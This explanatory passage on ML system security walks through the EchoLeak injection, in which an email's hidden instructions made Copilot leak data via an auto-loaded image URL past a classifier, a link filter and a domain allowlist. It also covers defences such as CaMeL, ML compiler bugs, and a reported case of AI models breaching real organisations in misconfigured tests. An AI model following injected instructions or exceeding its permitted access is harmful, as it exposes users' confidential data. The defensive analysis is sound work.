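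In January 2025 security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that let a single email make Copilot disclose confidential data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finished fixing it in May and Aim Labs published the findings on 11 June. The employee who received the email did not have to click on anything in it. When the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question, the attacker's text could enter the model's input. The model then followed the instructions in that text and wrote confidential data into a web address in its answer. The software that displayed the answer automatically tried to load an image from that address, which sent the data to the attacker.

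*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the attack got past each of Microsoft's several defences. A classifier for detecting prompt injection failed to recognise the email, and a filter that removed outside links missed one written in a less common style. The last defence limited which websites the page could contact, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an address on request, so a Microsoft server passed the stolen data on.

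A better model would have helped most against EchoLeak. The attack would have failed if the model had reliably distinguished the employee's question from instructions in a stranger's email. However, Microsoft already relied on the injection classifier for much of this, and the attackers found wording that got past it. The software that displayed the answer contributed equally to the failure. If it had loaded nothing automatically, the model's mistake would have produced an answer containing an odd address, and no data would have leaked unless the employee clicked it.

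The programmer Simon Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended version of an attack he had seen in a dozen other products. All of them gave a model access to private data, exposed it to text from strangers and provided a way to send data out. Designers can remove one of these features even when they can't improve the model. For example, the lesion company could display its summaries as plain text without links or images. A malicious letter could then still distort a summary but could not send it anywhere.

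Microsoft said that no attacker had used EchoLeak to reach customers' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. The researchers had shown that the theft was possible in a widely sold product, but not that criminals had attempted it.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

None of these attacks used the model's gradient, the ∇L in the fast gradient sign method. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers rarely do. Their team included academics as well as David Freeman of Meta and Hyrum Anderson of the security firm Robust Intelligence. They reason from economics that an attacker wants a result, such as a stolen password, and chooses the cheapest way to get it. Because the model is one component among many, the cheapest way is often to bypass it or to fool it with a trick that needs no mathematics.

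They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who made a similar point about criminals' costs. He wrote that the expense lies in building a tool that can produce many varied attacks without leaving an obvious mark on all of them, not in computing an adversarial example. He also asked why a defender should prioritize adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already get past detection.

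The model may be only a small part of a system, as in Facebook's defences against spam. A spammer's picture must pass three other layers before it reaches the model that judges its content. The first checks for automated activity, which prevents spammers from sending thousands of test pictures in quick succession. Another checks whether the account is fake or stolen, and a third checks for unusual behaviour, such as posting too fast. Spammers whom Facebook blocks usually don't learn which layer caught them, and the same picture may get a different response the next time. Most research papers assume an attacker who can query a single classifier freely and see each answer. Facebook's layers make that kind of attack difficult, but we can't infer from them whether anyone has tried it.

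Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples among real attacks. They searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They also examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers checked about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the model. The rest were merely unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had changed its logo.

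The 100 suspicious pages relied on simple tricks. The phishers altered the style of the company's name on 25 of them, blurred the logo on 23, and cropped it or other parts of the page on 20. Some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used such methods against text-recognition software for decades, and they still made the detector's results uncertain.

However, the sample contains only pages about which the detector was uncertain. A successful adversarial example could make the detector confident and wrong, and such a page would never have reached the human reviewers. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell from a finished page how its maker designed it. When they presented the work in 2023, their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)."

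Their other evidence comes from a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winners used 320 queries, the third-placed contestant 608 and the fourth-placed team 9,982.

The winning attack used the fewest queries, which is the usual measure of an attack's efficiency in research papers. But the winners were two specialists who relied on their knowledge of how web pages work and finished on the last of the 42 days, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The 42 days overstate the winners' effort, because they deliberately waited to see how their rivals did. Even so, the comparison shows that a count of queries leaves out the attacker's time and skill. The comparison is weaker evidence about crime, because contestants received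 an exact score for every attempt, which real phishers seldom get.

The research literature has too little evidence to settle how attacks enter through the software around a model. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning, published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. About 63 per cent ran tests on images, and only 5 per cent dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. One paper in five ran experiments on a real machine learning system, and only three gave the cost of an attack in money.

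Later work generally agrees about the difficulty. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* finds black-box attacks less effective against real cloud services than in earlier studies, which had reported success rates above 95 per cent with fewer than 1,000 queries. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that attackers on a network can neither see an intrusion detector's gradients nor query it. It also states that no real intruder is known to have used gradients, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for that claim, so the claim isn't independent confirmation. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports a gradient attack on a detector in use, and concedes that a real adversary might make random changes and keep the ones that work.

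### The argument and the four cases

Malicious model files fit the argument best. They are easy to make, they attack the program that loads them regardless of what the model does, and real attackers have published many of them. Smith and Ingram describe a similar attack from late 2022. Someone uploaded a malicious package to Python's public index under the name torchtriton, the same name as a PyTorch component. In some circumstances, the standard installation tool installed the malicious package instead of the real one, and the package then collected user names and private files. The attacker needed to know how the tool selected packages but didn't need to know anything about machine learning.

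The flaws in serving software support the claim that systems are easier to attack than models, but skilled researchers had to read the source code of complicated programs to find them. Once a flaw is public, attacks take less effort because other people can use it against any server whose owner hasn't installed the fix. The published evidence on Triton, vLLM and the rest comes from companies that look for flaws, so it shows what an attacker could do but not how often such attacks happen.

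Image scaling is an awkward case for the argument because the attack takes fairly demanding mathematics, even though it targets the scaling program and needs no access to the model's gradient. Trail of Bits had to work out which scaling method each product used and then calculate suitable pixel values. It then released a free tool that does the calculation, so the next attacker can skip most of the work. Gradient attacks that are too much work today could likewise become easy once somebody packages them well.

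EchoLeak partly contradicts the slogan on a poster by Apruzzese and colleagues that real attackers attack systems and not models. The EchoLeak email worked only because the model followed the instructions in it, so the attack was on both the model and the software around it. It used ordinary language rather than gradients, which agrees with the rest of the researchers' argument. The slogan suited classifiers better than it suits language models, which anyone can try to mislead in plain English.

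The economic argument is therefore a good guide to what a company should repair first, but it does not justify leaving a model undefended. How strong the argument is depends on the product. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that many attackers cannot reach the model they want to fool, but the lesion company puts its model on every user's phone. Apruzzese and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Sun and colleagues, which found that 41 per cent of the machine-learning phone apps it examined did nothing to protect their models. Someone who extracts the lesion model can compute its gradients directly.

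The company's threat model should therefore include gradient attacks and estimate how much effort they take compared with other attacks. For a user who wants a "looks harmless" result to show an insurer, the easiest attack is to photograph a friend's mole, which costs nothing and would work even if the classifier never made a mistake.

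## How can a system stay secure when its model is fooled?

A better model would reduce many attacks, but nobody knows how to build one that no input can mislead. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, note that adversarial examples in images remain an open problem after more than a decade of research. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, writes that nobody knows a reliable way to make a language model follow instructions in one part of its input while ignoring those in another. He considers a detector that catches 99 per cent of injections useless, because an attacker will look for the 1 per cent it misses.

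Recent tests support him. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a program that had six rounds to improve each injection. PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, had stopped all the fixed attacks in a standard test, but the improved injections succeeded in 28 per cent of cases when it protected an assistant running on GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard also removed so much harmless text that the assistant completed only 44 per cent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 67 per cent without it.

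It is safer to assume that some inputs will always mislead the model, and to design the rest of the system to limit the consequences.

### Design rules

An attacker who controls a model's input may also control its output, so designers should place a second trust boundary after the model. The program that receives the output should treat it as untrusted. The lesion app, for instance, should accept only a number between 0 and 1 from its classifier and show no result if it gets anything else. EchoLeak worked partly because Copilot's display software loaded a web address that the model had written.

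A well-formed answer can still be false, and the damage it does depends on what the system can do with it. The model should therefore have only the authority its task requires. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues go further and say that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The lesion company's letter summariser only needs to read one letter and return text, so it shouldn't have access to other patients' letters, an address book or a way to send email.

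These limits matter even without an outside attacker. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests relied on the surrounding system to confine the models, and when that system failed, the models' training did not prevent the breaches.

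Some products, such as an assistant that answers email, need to both read text from strangers and take actions. Designers can divide the work so that the component that chooses the actions never sees that text.

Consequential actions also need a check that doesn't rely on the same model, such as a fixed rule, another sensor or a person. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that reviewing an email by voice is much harder than reading it on a computer. Even a careful reader can miss data hidden in invisible characters.

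### CaMeL and an email request

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", applies these rules to an assistant that uses tools, programs it can call to read files or send email. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes the system. CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed splitting the assistant into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's answers by name and never reads their contents.

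Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that his address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model sees this request and a description of the tools. Before anything opens the notes, it writes a complete plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python. In simplified form, the plan might be:

```
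notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
address  = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes, type=Email)
title    = ask_quarantined("document Bob wants", notes, type=Text)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, ordinary software that uses no model to make decisions, runs the plan one line at a time. It fetches the notes and labels them. A label records where a value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*).

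The interpreter next passes the notes to the quarantined model, which must return an email address and then a title. Both inherit the notes' label because they come from the notes. The interpreter uses the title to fetch the document, whose label lists its permitted readers.

Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the labels and allows or denies the action. The policy might allow the email only if the user already trusts the recipient with the document. The system could ask the user before sending to an unknown address.

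Suppose an attacker has added two sentences to the notes. The first is an instruction to delete the user's files, which has no effect because the quarantined model has no tools and the plan doesn't include a deletion. The second gives the attacker's address as Bob's new one. The quarantined model may well return that address, since it has the right format, and in Willison's original design the assistant would then send the document to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues identified this weakness and added the labels and policies to fix it. With these, the interpreter finds that the address came from the notes and isn't one the user trusts, so it stops before sending the document.

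If Bob's real address is also new to the system, the user gets the same question even when there is no attack. A user who sees such questions every day may start approving them without reading them.

### The score on AgentDojo

AgentDojo tests assistants on 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, workplace-chat and travel settings, and includes 35 goals that an attacker might pursue through injected text. Ma and colleagues re-ran CaMeL on the 57 tasks in banking, chat and travel. Their attacks used improved injections, and the table gives their results as percentages.

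| Model | Ordinary tasks completed, undefended | Ordinary tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 | 26.3 | 52.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2 | 52.6 | 8.7 | 1.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63.2 | 28.1 | 34.7 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5 | 38.6 | 16.5 | 0.5 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 70.2 | 40.4 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

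CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced performance on ordinary tasks the most. The few attacks that succeeded against it were all in the travel tasks. Some of these may be scoring errors. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that in one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation, the assistant quoted a hotel review word for word, and the benchmark counted this as obeying the review.

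*SecureClaw* (2026) describes another re-run of CaMeL, on all 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the ordinary tasks, while the SecureClaw system completed 59. The SecureClaw team and Ma and colleagues each designed a rival defence, so both had little reason to tune CaMeL for its best score.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, report smaller losses on a different benchmark, in which several agents work together on professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. The team, which includes one of CaMeL's designers, ran it without policies. Policies would probably have blocked more tasks.

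The losses arise mainly because an ordinary assistant can look at a tool's result before deciding what to do next, whereas CaMeL's planner has to write code for results it hasn't seen. Developers must therefore describe the format of every tool's output in advance. In the re-run by Ma and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini completed 70 per cent of the travel tasks with or without CaMeL, but CaMeL reduced its score on the chat tasks from 95 to 43 per cent.

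CaMeL also costs more to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that with GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task needed 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text under CaMeL as with no defence. Somebody has to write and maintain the policies too, and they are essential. In the re-runs in *The LLMbda Calculus*, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against an assistant running on MiMo-v2.5 when the policies were off. Turning them on blocked every attack, but the assistant then completed far fewer tasks.

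Whether newer models need this much protection is debatable. CaMeL lowered Claude-Haiku-4.5's score on ordinary tasks by about 30 points, and the attack success rate it reduced was already below 2 per cent. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 injected cases without any defence. They warn against treating this as immunity, because adaptive attacks in large-scale tests have succeeded against every frontier model evaluated. A low success rate also offers less protection when attackers can easily make many attempts. If one injected email in a thousand works, an attacker who sends 10,000 can expect about ten successes. A company might accept that risk for an assistant that suggests restaurants, but not for one that makes payments.

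### What CaMeL does not protect

CaMeL can't verify that the information it passes on is true. If an injection makes the quarantined model write a false summary, the assistant may still deliver that summary to the intended recipient. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, even though it may contain malicious text that the user copied from a website. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists both as gaps in CaMeL's protection, along with side channels, which leak information indirectly, for example through the time a task takes.

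Some requests ask the assistant to treat data as instructions. "Pay the bill in this file" names the action, but "do everything on the to-do list on this web page" leaves the choice to whoever edits the page. Against an undefended assistant on GPT-4o-mini, the improved injections of Ma and colleagues succeeded in 79 per cent of cases like the to-do list, though there were only 24 of these, and in 32 per cent of cases where the user had specified everything. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL's planner, when asked to follow the instructions in a file, wrote a program that had an option for every tool and chose among them based on the file's contents. With CaMeL's policies off, an attacker who could edit the file could use any tool.

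Even a sensible plan may contain branches, and false data can steer the assistant into the wrong one. This is a bigger problem for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for everything the screen might show. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of frontier models. An injection couldn't add a new action, but a disguised advertisement could still trick the agent into clicking on it. Policies help little here because the effect of a click depends on what is under it.

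Connecting several protected agents can also undo the protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent collected details of job applicants from a database agent and passed a summary to a messaging agent. All three ran CaMeL, but the messaging agent treated whatever it received as its user's request, so an injection in the database reached its planner as a trusted instruction. The messaging agent then emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

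The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. Across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases with no defence, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. The change lowered performance on the professional tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

CaMeL's policies examine one action at a time, so they can't easily enforce a rule such as "close every incident ticket before finishing". Nikolaou and colleagues address this with CaMeLoT, which translates the plan into a diagram of possible steps. A program called a model checker examines every path through the diagram before any tool runs, so the assistant doesn't have to stop halfway through a bad plan. If a path breaks a rule, the planner gets a description of it and tries again. CaMeLoT simplifies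 loops in a way that can make it reject safe plans.

### Simpler designs for narrower tasks

Many products don't need an assistant as flexible as CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, several of whom helped design CaMeL, think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They describe six patterns that restrict what an agent can do, and apply them to ten example products.

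In the strictest pattern, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results, so injections in the data can't affect it. But it can do little more than match a request to one of those actions. A looser pattern lets the model write a fixed list of tool calls before it reads any data. Injected text can't add a call, but it can change what goes into one. For example, an assistant limited to finding and moving files might still move private files to a public drive.

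Another pattern gives each document to a separate model that can return only something simple, such as yes or no, so a malicious document can corrupt only its own answer. Two more patterns are Willison's pair of models and the program-writing approach that CaMeL uses. The sixth removes the user's request from the model's input before the model replies, which protects against some malicious users.

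If the lesion company wanted its app to remind users of appointments mentioned in clinic letters, it could use one model call per letter. The model would return a date or nothing, and ordinary code would check that the date was in the coming year and create the reminder. A malicious letter could cause one false reminder. The company would not need a planner or labels, and it could test the date-checking code in the usual way.

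### Checks around a classifier

The lesion classifier has no instructions to keep separate from its data, but the other rules still apply. Shaw argues that we need more confidence in a system when the consequences of failure are worse, and when it is more automated, because people are then less likely to notice a problem and step in. A doctor can correct a false alarm, but a wrong "harmless" may go unnoticed, so the app should say "harmless" only when every check agrees and otherwise send the user to a doctor.

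Some checks can be simple range checks. The app could reject photographs that are blurred or too dark, or that contain colours skin doesn't have. The colour check would catch the blue sticker from the earlier backdoor example, but not a skin-coloured trigger. On phones with a depth sensor, the app could measure the mole and refer the user if it exceeded a size set by dermatologists. It could also ask whether the mole had grown or bled, and refer anyone who answered yes. A dermatologist could decide borderline results.

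The company might instead add a second classifier. Suppose each classifier misses 5 per cent of melanomas. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same melanoma in 0.25 per cent of cases (0.05 × 0.05). But the two may have learned from the same photographs, with too few melanomas on dark skin, and so fail on the same patients. If the second misses half of the melanomas that the first misses, both fail in 2.5 per cent of cases (0.05 × 0.5), ten times as many as if their mistakes were independent.

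More generally, when each check misses a fraction *p* of melanomas and the correlation between their failures is ρ,

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Two checks fail independently when their correlation is 0 and always fail together when it is 1. For *p* = 0.05, a correlation of only 0.1 raises joint misses from 25 to about 73 in 10,000.

A less accurate check can therefore add more protection than a more accurate one if its errors are independent of the classifier's. Suppose the questions about growth and bleeding miss 30 per cent of melanomas, independently of the classifier. Both then miss 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5 per cent of melanomas, or 150 in 10,000, compared with 250 for the two similar classifiers. To check for independence, the company would need to measure the questions' miss rate on melanomas that the classifier had missed, and a test with 1,000 melanomas would provide only about 50 of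 those. Extra checks also cause more false alarms. If two independent checks each flag 10 per cent of harmless moles, together they flag 19 per cent.

These figures describe ordinary patients, but an attacker will look for inputs that defeat both checks. Foerster and colleagues found this when they tried two such checks on their computer-using agent. The first compared the picture on the screen with the web page's underlying code, but an attacker who writes part of the page can put the same falsehood in both. The second asked another model to review the agent's answer, but altered images could make a wrong answer look reasonable to the second model.

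A user who wants a "looks harmless" result for an insurer controls the photograph, the answers to the questions and the phone, so none of the automatic checks is independent of that user. An independent check would be for a clinic to confirm the patient's identity and take the photograph itself.

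## What does a machine learning compiler do, and how do its errors go unnoticed?

The lesion app processes each photograph with code that a compiler generated from the trained model for the phone's chip. If the compiler made a mistake, the app can give a wrong answer about a genuine photograph taken by a clinic, even though the trained model is sound. Such mistakes are hard to spot because even correctly compiled code rarely gives exactly the same numbers as the original model.

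### From a graph to machine code

Developers usually write a model with a framework such as PyTorch, which supplies ready-made operations. The compiler first turns the model's code into a graph. Each node is an operation, such as multiplying by the weights, and each connection carries an array of numbers from one operation to the next (Wen, Wang and Jiao, *Deep Learning Compilers*, 2026). The graph is the first of several intermediate representations, the forms a model takes between the developer's code and machine code.

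The compiler then simplifies the graph. It calculates in advance any result that depends only on fixed numbers, merges duplicate calculations and deletes operations whose results are never used. It also performs operator fusion, which combines several operations into one piece of code. Suppose part of the lesion model multiplies every number in an array by a weight, adds a constant and replaces negative results with zero. If the chip runs these operations separately, each one reads the whole array from main memory and writes it back, which makes six transfers. Fused code does all three steps on each number before moving to the next, so it needs only two transfers.

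The savings can be large because moving data often takes longer than the arithmetic. Wen and colleagues found that compiling a chain of simple operations made it run 8.2 times faster on an NVIDIA graphics chip and cut its extra memory use from 192 to 32 megabytes. They saw no gain for attention, a central operation in language models, because most of its running time goes to calculations that already have highly optimised code.

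Next, the compiler translates the graph into a lower-level representation. This step determines how arrays are arranged in memory, how many bits represent each number, and how large arrays are cut into tiles that fit in the chip's small, fast memory. Many compilers try a range of tile sizes and keep the fastest, a process called autotuning. Finally, the compiler produces machine code, often using an ordinary compiler such as LLVM.

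The lesion company might use TVM, an open-source compiler that accepts models from several frameworks and produces code for many kinds of chip, including those in small devices. XLA is Google's compiler, used mainly for models written in TensorFlow or JAX. One version, XLA:TPU, generates code for TPUs, Google's own machine learning chips. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, works while the program is running, and developers use it to speed up both training and the finished model. Microsoft's ONNX Runtime runs models saved in ONNX, a file format that many frameworks can write. It optimises the graph but mostly relies on ready-made code for each operation, so it is only partly a compiler.

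### Why results change when nothing is broken

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. The usual 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Around 100 million, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart. If a program adds 1 to −100,000,000, the exact answer of −99,999,999 falls in a gap, and the computer rounds it back to −100,000,000. The order of an addition can therefore change its result:

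(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

Both calculations follow the rules of 32-bit arithmetic. A model may add thousands of products to get a single number, and a compiler often changes the order of the additions so that different parts of the chip can share the work. Fused code may also keep extra digits between two operations where the original program would have rounded.

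Compiled and uncompiled results usually differ only slightly. Across five small test programs, Wen and colleagues found that the largest difference ranged from about 0.0000002 to 0.00005. Even so, a lesion model with a threshold of 0.5 could score a photograph of a borderline mole at 0.50001 before compilation and 0.49999 afterwards, which would change the answer.

Miscompilation is a compiler error that produces code whose results differ from what the source specifies. For example, a loop might skip the last row of an image. The resulting error may be large or small, and it may affect only a few inputs.

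This makes differential testing of a compiled model difficult, because the company has to choose how much difference to tolerate. If it allows 0.001, it will miss a miscompilation that shifts scores by 0.0005, but if it allows none, rounding will cause a false alarm for almost every photograph.

### The Anthropic incident

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a compiler bug that degraded some answers from Claude, its family of language models, in August and September 2025. The bug affected the step that chooses the next token, a word or part of a word. The model calculates a probability for every possible token. The software then discards the least likely ones and picks at random from the rest, which typically make up 99 or 99.9 per cent of the total probability.

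The software has to find the most probable tokens quickly, even though the calculation is spread over many chips. On TPUs, Anthropic used an operation called approximate top-k, which saves time by allowing errors among the least probable tokens in the list. Those errors should hardly matter, but the operation should never drop the most probable token.

The trouble began with a different bug, which Anthropic noticed in December 2024. Its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the randomness setting was zero, which should make the software choose that token every time. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the bug to a mismatch in precision. The model calculated probabilities in 16 bits, but XLA could run some operations in 32 bits because the chip handles 32-bit operations faster. For example, if the highest probability were 0.3017, the 16-bit format would round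 it to about 0.3008. If one operation recorded the maximum as 0.3017 and another searched the rounded figures for a token that reached it, the search would find nothing.

An XLA setting permits this extra precision and is on by default, so the compiler was behaving as designed. In late August 2025 (Anthropic gives both the 25th and the 26th), the company deployed code that fixed the mismatch. At the same time, the company removed the December workaround because the engineers believed they had dealt with the root cause.

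However, the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug in approximate top-k. For certain batch sizes (the number of inputs processed together) and model configurations, the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results and lost the most probable token.

Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September, about ten days after deploying it. Users' complaints about Claude Opus 3 were also consistent with the bug, so the company reversed the change there on 12 September, after about 18 days. It couldn't reproduce the fault on Claude Sonnet 4 but reversed the change on that model too, as a precaution. The bug did not affect customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms. Anthropic doesn't say what share of requests the bug affected.

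Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, checked some outputs by hand and released changes to a small group first. None of this caught the bug, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If the software picks an odd word, the model may still finish the sentence sensibly and get the right answer, so it passes a benchmark that checks only the answer. The scores also varied enough by chance to hide a small decline.

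The bug was also hard to reproduce. It could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time. Two unrelated faults added to the confusion. One sent requests to the wrong servers, and the other occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, so they had few examples to study.

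Anthropic switched to an exact version of top-k, which had become much faster since the company first chose the approximate one, and moved some related operations to 32 bits, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It also worked with the XLA team to fix the compiler, developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working software from broken, and planned to run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve customers. The lesion company could learn from the continuous checks, since a test before release covers only the conditions somebody thought to include.

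### Google's search for silent errors

In *XLA from the Trenches*, Cano, Saadat and colleagues (2026) report on a large search for errors in XLA:TPU by engineers at Google. They divide failures into three classes:

- **Compile-time crashes.** The compiler stops before it produces any code. Strictly speaking, this is not a miscompilation, and the error message shows where to look.
- **Runtime crashes and hangs.** The compiler produces faulty code, which fails visibly on the chip, for instance because it uses a memory address outside the permitted range.
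- **Silent numerical miscompilations.** The code runs to the end and gives wrong numbers. Users may think that they have a poor model or an unstable training run.

The compiler already had more than 40,000 tests. Repeating them with different number formats and array shapes gives nearly 200,000 test cases, and running these once on all the supported chips and simulators takes well over a million runs. Silent errors still escape because there are far more possible combinations than tests. If a compiler makes ten choices about an operation and each has four options, it can compile that one operation in about a million ways (4¹⁰).

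In a sample of about 200,000 programs from Google's data centres, more than 40 per cent had over 10,000 operations, even with each fused group counted as one. Some errors also appear only after long training, when a model learns more slowly than it should. Repeating such training for every change to the compiler would cost too much.

Cano and colleagues first built a fuzzer that generates random but valid programs and compares the chip's results with those of a slower reference program. Random programs seldom resemble real models, so the team then adapted Google's autotuner, which already ran important operations from real models with many tile sizes to find the fastest. They made it compare the results as well, which added almost no overhead. Changing the tile size should change the results only by rounding error, so a larger difference suggests a bug.

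The team later used AI agents to read the compiler's source code, write fuzzers for particular parts of it and draft repairs. Other agents reviewed the repairs, and human maintainers had to approve each one.

False alarms were a serious problem because, in the team's experience, engineers start to ignore alerts if even 5 per cent are false. For example, a random negative number might reach a square root and produce "not a number", a special value that computers treat as unequal even to itself. The test would then report a difference between two identical results. To prevent this, the team works backwards through a program to find inputs that keep every operation valid.

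When a whole model gives a wrong answer, the team finds the operation responsible using a form of bisection, which narrows down a fault by testing smaller pieces. Its software splits the graph into pieces that can run alone and tests each on a TPU with realistic inputs. It compares the result with that of an unfused version of the same piece and, if they disagree, with that of the reference program. Only a piece that fails both comparisons goes on to closer inspection.

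A fused piece may still contain hundreds of operations. Splitting it to save the intermediate results changes the code that the compiler generates and often makes the bug disappear. The team instead pauses the chip while it is running the unchanged fused code and reads the intermediate values directly.

In one case, a program rounded each number to 16 bits, converted it back to 32 bits and subtracted it from the original to measure the rounding error. The compiler skipped both conversions because its default policy was to keep intermediate values in 32 bits. The compiled program therefore subtracted each number from itself, and all 131,072 results were zero. When engineers split the fused code, the numbers were stored in memory as 16-bit values and the results were correct.

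As in Anthropic's first problem, the compiler had kept more precision than the program specified. Extra precision is usually harmless, but this program was meant to measure what rounding had removed. Whether a difference counts as rounding or miscompilation depends on what the source code specifies, so a test that measures only the size of the difference can't distinguish the two.

By the time of the paper, the work had led to fixes for over 142 bugs, and 103 further findings were under review. About 43 per cent of the defects were in the lowest-level part of the compiler, which arranges data for the chip's circuits, and 25 per cent were in the part that simplifies the graph. One defect caused an instruction to write a value at position 5 of an array to overwrite position 261 as well. The compiler stored positions in 8 bits, which can hold only 256 different values, so 261 wrapped round to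 5.

At least two of the bugs reached customers. In one, the compiler added up partial results in several passes, but an attempt to save a few bytes of memory made later passes overwrite the total instead of adding to it. Partial results of 3 and 4 would have given 4 instead of 7. A customer's evaluation scores fell by a factor of 100. The fuzzer had flagged the problem a few days earlier, but nobody had finished fixing it. The other bug made a customer's search system silently lose about 30 per cent of its top-ranked results. A fix was already under way when the customer complained.

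These cases support the team's claim that its fuzzers find bugs that matter. The total of 142 bugs doesn't show how often XLA gives users wrong answers, because the team steered its agents away from crashes and towards silent errors, and many of the bugs appeared only with settings that no customer was using yet. The total also doesn't show how many bugs remain, because testing can miss bugs. Other researchers try to prove parts of a compiler correct instead.

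### Silent bugs in torch.compile

PyTorch's developers discuss bugs in public, so outsiders can study them. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) manually sorted 2,542 closed reports that mentioned torch.compile and identified 116 confirmed bugs that had made compiled models give wrong outputs without warning. Of the 296 reports that PyTorch's developers marked as high priority over one year, 57 concerned wrong outputs from torch.compile. A silent bug of this kind prevented the language model OLMo from training properly.

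Of the 116 bugs, 44 arose when the compiler translated operations into simpler ones or into low-level code, and 39 involved memory. In a typical memory bug, two names in a program refer to the same array, and the program changes the array through one of them. The compiler doesn't keep a correct record that the names share an array, so the change doesn't appear under the other name. Another 23 bugs came from building or reusing the graph, and the remaining 10 had other causes, such as a setting that allowed less accurate arithmetic.

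Li and colleagues then ran five existing fuzzers on versions of PyTorch that contained 77 of these bugs. Together the fuzzers found 26. They found none of the 15 bugs that involved the graph, partly because they run each compiled model only once.

A test that ran the model only once would have missed one of the bugs in the study. A small model was supposed to return the next number in a list each time it ran, giving 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, but the compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 because the compiler had wrongly reused an old graph. Most of the other graph bugs the fuzzers missed appeared only in programs that used Python or PyTorch features the fuzzers rarely put in their test programs.

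Li and colleagues built AlignGuard to see whether past bugs could guide a better search for new ones. It uses a language model to extract the pattern behind an old bug and alter PyTorch's existing tests to fit it. AlignGuard found 23 new silent bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them and marked 14 as high priority. This is good evidence that the patterns recur, though it doesn't show how AlignGuard would do on the 77 bugs used to judge the other fuzzers.

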